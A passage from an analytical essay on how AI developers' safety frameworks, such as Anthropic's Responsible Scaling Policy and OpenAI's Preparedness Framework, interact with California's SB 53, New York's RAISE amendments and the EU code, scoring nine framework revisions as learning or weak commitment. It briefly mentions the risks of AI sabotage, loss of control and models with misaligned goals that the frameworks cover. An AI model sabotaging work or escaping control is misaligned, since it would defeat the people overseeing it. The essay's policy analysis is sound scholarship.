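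Few people can formally object to a change. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE amendments explicitly create no right for private parties to sue over violations. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, or report activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground could cover a lawful change that created such a danger. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update their directors on the reports every quarter. The RAISE amendments contain no equivalent protection.

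In his November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger outside checks through legislation on testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might see the effects of a weaker rule earlier than a regulator who receives only the text of the revised framework.

### The documents companies wrote for these laws

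Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic uses it to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

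OpenAI published its equivalent on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's duties began. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which document it had relied on until then. The most likely candidate is the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific duties in California and the EU.

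OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU term "systemic risk" but includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from a model's development, storage, use or deployment. That wording closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year, which matches the legal minimum. Those who can propose updates include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

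The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess. This risk is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI could drop persuasion from its voluntary framework on its own authority, but it cannot do the same with manipulation in its EU assessments while it remains a signatory.

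### Which document the law binds

Both companies present the separate legal document as the one that meets their statutory duties. On that reading, California can penalise Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework but not for breaking the RSP. Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on using models inside the company. His complaint therefore matters more than one about a difference in wording between two policies normally would.

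The attorney general could dispute this reading. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP arguably fits. Anthropic writes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". But Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for much larger dangers, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The companies' reading seems more natural because the law requires each of them to publish a framework on ten subjects, and one complete document can do that.

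Even on the companies' reading, the law applies to some statements in their voluntary texts. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a false claim in the RSP about existing safeguards could violate it, but an honest announcement that the company has withdrawn a promise would not.

When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon such commitments later. This is true of commitments in the compliance framework. About two months later, Anthropic rewrote its separate Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. It did so openly, but it published a justification because of its own policy, and on its reading of SB 53 the law did not require one.

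A company can revise its voluntary framework without changing the legal one, as long as its practice still matches the legal one. If OpenAI changed a testing method that appears in both documents, it would have to update both or risk violating the legal one. It would have no duty to the state if it withdrew a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

This separation gives companies a reason to keep the legal document general. They can be penalized for breaking a precise promise there and must publish a justification for any material change to it, but neither applies to the same promise in a voluntary policy. The separation could also encourage companies to promise more in their voluntary policies, since they can try an ambitious safeguard without risking a fine if it proves unworkable. Comparing the specific promises in each pair of documents would show which effect is stronger.

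### Revisions and enforcement so far

The number of times Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their legal documents is unverified. By 4 December 2026, Anthropic's document had existed for 350 days and OpenAI's for 190. In that time, Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP, which is voluntary and separate from the document its legal duties depend on.

ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) tracks the page announcing OpenAI's framework, not the framework itself. It records editorial changes to that page in July, such as the removal of an option to listen to the post.

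Anthropic's first yearly review under SB 53 is due around the end of 2026. If the review leads to no changes, the law does not require the company to publish the result.

New York could not have enforced its framework duties by December 2026, because they had not yet begun. It is unverified whether California or the EU had opened an inquiry into a framework change by then. California's attorney general can collect a penalty only through a civil action, so a penalty would normally leave a public court record. An early inquiry might not leave a public record, and the EU treats the information that developers send to the AI Office as confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on disclosures by protected employees. Those reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show that employees raised concerns without identifying the company or framework.

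## Judging whether a revision shows learning or weak commitment

California makes a developer justify a material change to the framework the law requires, but sets no standard for a good justification. Readers must therefore judge whether a company revised its framework because it had learned something or because a promise had become inconvenient. Scholars of regulation have developed the first explanation and economists the second, and readers can use their theories to decide what to check.

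### The case for learning

People who write rules for a poorly understood risk will get some of them wrong. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen, 2010) describes how regulators can prepare for this by revising their rules when relevant knowledge appears and also working to produce that knowledge. The paper found few US programmes for environmental, health and safety risks that did both.

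The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air pollution limits every five years, so a review does not depend on a limit having become inconvenient. When the agency set its first limit on fine particles in 1997, Congress also paid for research into how these particles harm health. In 2012 the agency cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

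Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin found a related method in the European Union, which they call experimentalist governance. It suits problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. In *Learning from Difference* (2008), they describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the goals in their own ways.
3. They report their results and compare them with those of others who tried different methods. A body that makes poor progress must explain itself and correct its approach.
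4. Everyone revises the goals and methods in light of the comparison.

On this view, a framework that never changed would be worrying. Anthropic's practice fits part of the theory, because the company supported a laboratory trial to gather more evidence about its models' biological risks and cited the ambiguous results as one reason for restructuring its policy. But the companies' frameworks lack most of the third step. Outsiders can compare published results, but no other body can demand a correction. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

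### The case for weak commitment

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sincere promise may fail to convince anyone. A plan that is best when a government announces it can stop being best by the time the government has to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences. People who foresee this build anyway.

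The same reasoning applies to a company's promise to pause. Let *c* be what the company would lose by keeping the promise when the time comes, and *r* what it would lose by rewriting it, including public trust. If the company simply compares the two, it keeps the promise when *c* is less than *r* and rewrites it when *c* is greater. For example, if *r* is 20, the company would keep a promise to run tests with a *c* of 5 but rewrite a promise to pause with a *c* of 100.

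If a company loses nothing by rewriting its promises, it will keep only those that require what it would have done anyway. Outsiders who understand this should expect the same behaviour with or without the promises.

In practice, *r* is above zero. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) that the fear of losing credibility can make a government keep its commitments, up to a point. Karnofsky took about a year to bring about the 2026 rewrite, and his account of it suggests that concern for its reputation restrained Anthropic for a while.

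What Anthropic kept and dropped in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is consistent with both learning and weak commitment. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which it had found manageable, as a firm commitment, and moved protection against theft by the most capable states into its recommendations for the industry. The formula predicts that a company will keep duties that are easy to meet and drop burdensome ones. A company that was learning would also keep what had proved workable and drop what had proved impossible for it to do alone.

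Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow to change except in an emergency. For instance, they suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years. This would also slow learning, but a rule can allow for both commitment and learning. The people who write it can state in advance which evidence would lead them to change it, and let someone else decide whether that evidence exists.

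### Speed and binding force

A text that changes often can still be binding if the people who must obey it cannot change it on their own. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Strong binding force | Weak binding force |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes often** | US tax code; web-certificate rules | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| **Changes rarely** | Sherman Act | Asilomar AI Principles; NIST's frameworks |

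The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements that researchers and executives endorsed in 2017. They include a call to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, but nobody has the job of enforcing the principles. Anthropic changes its Roadmap every few weeks, and the goals in it are not hard commitments.

The examples in all four cells show that how often a document is revised does not determine how binding it is, although they cannot show how often the two go together. Taxpayers have to obey the tax code however many times Congress amends it, and a certificate authority needs the votes of software makers to relax a rule. But an AI company writes its own framework, applies it and judges whether it has complied. That is why the RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both in the right-hand column, although Anthropic revises its framework often and OpenAI rarely does.

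### Five tests for a revision

These tests apply to one revision at a time:

1. **Did it tighten or loosen a duty?** Apply the old and new texts to the same facts. The company has loosened a duty if it may now do something that the old text did not allow. This can be reasonable, because some precautions turn out to be useless.
2. **Would the duty soon have applied?** Find the next occasion on which the company would have had to follow the old rule. A relaxation less than about 90 days before that occasion is suspicious. It may still be innocent, since people often find the flaws in a rule when they first have to use it.
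3. **Did the company cite new evidence?** Look for a test result, an incident or a problem in using the text that it did not know about when it wrote the old version. An argument that it could have made at the time does not count.
4. **How much notice did it give?** Count the days from publication to the effective date. Notice gives outsiders time to object and makes it harder to use a revision to escape a duty that is about to apply.
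5. **Could anyone outside management block it?** Find out who had to approve the change. A right to be consulted is weaker than a veto.

The 90-day limit is arbitrary, and a company that planned ahead could revise a duty earlier. The tests also rely on the reasons companies publish, which may not be the ones that persuaded their leaders.

### Who can block a change to the RSP

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore refuse a change, and some of its members come from outside the company's management. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report from October 2026, names Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as lead independent director. It also reports that the chief executive of Novartis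 and a former White House official make up the board's safety and risk committee.

The policy requires management to consult the trust, but not to get its consent. The trustees have more influence over who sits on the board, because a special class of shares lets them elect a majority of the directors. If they disliked a revision, they could elect different directors, who might reverse it.

According to The Standard, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the remaining directors and shareholder proposals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

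The RSP's changelog lists only versions that the board approved, so it does not show how often the board refused or altered a proposal. Outsiders can therefore tell that directors could block a change, but not how hard it is to persuade them.

OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its framework after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers it unlikely that the group, the board or the board's safety committee would object to what leadership wanted, or that an objection would succeed.

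### Scoring the revisions

All nine revisions get the same result on the fourth and fifth tests. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by its effective date, which allows it to give no advance notice. Its policy page dates the entry for each version up to 3.3 to the day that version took effect. OpenAI gave no later effective date for version 2. No revision needed the consent of anyone outside the company and its board.

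The other three tests give the readings in the table, according to these rules:

- **Learning:** the company cited new evidence or experience and did not loosen a duty that would soon have applied.
- **Weak commitment:** it loosened such a duty without citing new evidence or experience.
- **Mixed:** it loosened such a duty and cited new evidence or experience.
- **Stronger commitment:** it added to its duties or to outsiders' powers and loosened nothing.
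- **Undecided:** the direction or the timing is too uncertain to judge.

| Revision | Direction | Would a loosened duty soon have applied? | New evidence or experience | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | Mixed | Yes, the three-month testing deadline | Yes, a year of using the policy | Mixed |
| RSP 2.1 | Mixed | Yes, in about two months | No, only an argument | Weak commitment |
| RSP 2.2 | Looser | Yes, within 17 days | No, only an argument | Weak commitment |
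| RSP 3.0 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Probably | Yes, test results and experience with safeguards | Mixed |
| RSP 3.1 | Mostly clarification | No sign of it | Yes, readers' comments | Learning |
| RSP 3.2 | Stricter | No duty loosened | None cited | Stronger commitment |
| RSP 3.3 | Unclear | Possibly | No, only an argument | Undecided |
| RSP 3.4 | Mixed | Yes, at an assessment a week later | Partly, problems found in discussion | Mixed |
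| OpenAI version 2 | Mixed | Yes, by OpenAI's own forecast | Yes, a flaw in its testing method | Mixed |

Of the nine revisions, four are mixed, two suggest weak commitment, one shows learning, one shows stronger commitment, and one is undecided. Each label applies to a whole version, so one important clause can decide it. Version 2.1, for example, would look much better if Anthropic had not dropped a promise, because its other main changes added thresholds.

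Version 2.0 also loosened one rule in a way that is easy to miss. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The changelog describes eleven changes in version 2.0 but omits this one. Karnofsky is right that readers had always had a warning, but the warning in the first version covered far fewer situations.

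It is unclear whether version 3.3 shows learning or weak commitment, because its threshold for novel weapons rests on a different idea from the old one. A model might replace a scarce specialist without doing much for a state programme that already employs several, or the reverse. The new threshold is probably harder to reach because it requires harm on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic had said in February that it could no longer make a strong argument that its models' biological risks were low, so its models may have been close to the old threshold.

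### The hard cases

In RSP 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, shortly before it first had to meet the standard. Its reasons are plausible, but it could have made the same argument 211 days earlier, in October 2024, when it clarified in version 2.0 which attackers the standard covered. The changelog does not identify any new fact that Anthropic learned in between. A dated threat analysis from early 2025 could be evidence that the revision reflected learning.

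Anthropic cited more evidence for the RSP 3.0 rewrite than for any other revision, but the evidence supports some changes better than others. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to stop relying on fixed thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could also wait. Anthropic says it previously handled such uncertainty by putting the relevant safeguards in place. It justified dropping the commitment mainly with its argument about careless competitors, and it said that situation had not yet arisen.

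The timing is also awkward. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an affirmative case if a model crossed the lower threshold for AI research, identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the requirement. The practical loss may have been small, since Anthropic was already writing sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, but no rule now required an affirmative case. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why.

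The same analysis includes a defence of version 3.0 that the tests would not capture. Under the old policy, reaching one of the higher thresholds would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A company that judges whether it has reached its own thresholds can avoid a commitment without revising it. In November 2026, when the consequences were lighter, Anthropic did declare that it had met the threshold for AI research. This fits the argument, although one case is weak support.

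**RSP 3.2.** Version 3.2 fails the third test because Anthropic cited no evidence for giving the trust power over external reviews. But it is the only one of the nine revisions whose main effect was to increase binding force. The trust can now require a review that management does not want and reject a reviewer whom management prefers. However, the review can be private and cannot stop a release. Anthropic could also remove the trust's power in a later version; it would have to consult the trust but would not need its consent.

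In RSP 3.4, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI research a week before the cutoff date for its next assessment. METR later found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by that date. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic timed the change to influence the assessment.

However, whether a steady pace of progress should count matters little until a company is near the threshold. Anthropic announced 125 days later that it had met even the narrower definition. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of the policy by the eve of its share offering. If Anthropic wanted to avoid the threshold, the new wording helped it for only a few months.

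Version 3.4 also made smaller changes. Anthropic notes that its previous Risk Report already met the new duty to disclose every redaction, so that change is less strict than it sounds. Giving fewer employees access to complete reports did loosen the framework.

### How the scores compare with published assessments

Williams and Freund have a similarly mixed view of version 3.0. They conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments and became more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they stress that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they became more positive after studying the new Roadmap and Risk Reports.

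They were less worried than others about the commitment to pause, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies here, since withdrawing the promise changed little for informed readers if they never expected the company to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stresses that other people believed the promise and acted on it. The two assessments therefore differ partly over what people had expected, which comparing the texts cannot settle.

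Mowshowitz takes the time-inconsistency argument further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads version 3.0 as a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The same reasoning would apply to version 2.2, which had the same approval procedure. But version 2.2 made a clearer promise, so breaking or withdrawing that promise did more damage to Anthropic's reputation.

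Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, included the rewrite in a list of actions that made him doubt Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that chief executive Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biological topics, its delay in releasing its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

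Amodei's list is evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders care about. In the formula's terms, they may see a lower net cost in being careful than a purely commercial company would. The list is not evidence that a promise is hard to rewrite, and that difficulty would matter if the leaders changed or came under greater pressure.

The score for OpenAI's version 2 also agrees with the most detailed review. In the beta version, OpenAI promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its test results. Version 2 provides for outside review only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording weaker but more honest because, by its account, OpenAI had ignored the old promise. The review also welcomes the clause about rivals, since OpenAI would at least have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. OpenAI presented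 the revision as a set of targeted improvements that would make its safeguards more rigorous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed more broadly that all three leading companies had retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them. The scores partly support this for Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim fits Google DeepMind less well, judging by the changes the company has highlighted. It added a threshold for manipulation in version 3.0 and raised its recommended security in 3.1, which was an improvement overall according to a published review. ARI's claim could still be true of Google DeepMind's conduct, because a company can get round a promise without changing the text.

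### When the text stays the same and practice moves on

The tests apply only to revisions, so they cannot detect a company that leaves a promise in place but stops keeping it. According to the review of OpenAI's version 2, this happened under the beta version. OpenAI had promised the outside audits, tests of model versions specially trained for each kind of misuse, and a search for unknown categories of risk. The reviewer says that OpenAI ignored all three promises.

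If so, the beta looked stable for 484 days partly because nobody had updated it to match what the company did. The revision that removed the audit promise then looked like a loosening, although the company's safety practices may not have changed. Comparing each new version with the company's recent behaviour, as well as with the old text, can help show whether practice changed too.

A reader can look for this problem by listing the promises that leave a public trace, such as a test, a report or an outside review, and checking them against the documents the company publishes with each new model. Only people inside the company can see whether it kept its other promises. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board but can choose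 whether to tell the public.

A company's practice can also become stricter than its framework. OpenAI introduced new monitoring in 2026 without revising its framework. On 30 November that year, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.1 of its framework, it had made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought it should.

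The pause weakens the claim that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it would never be willing to stop. A few weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the share-offering documents that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But the pause is voluntary. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing a dangerous model, use the escape clause, or amend the policy in public. It can now end the pause without doing any of these, unless one of its remaining commitments to delay applies.
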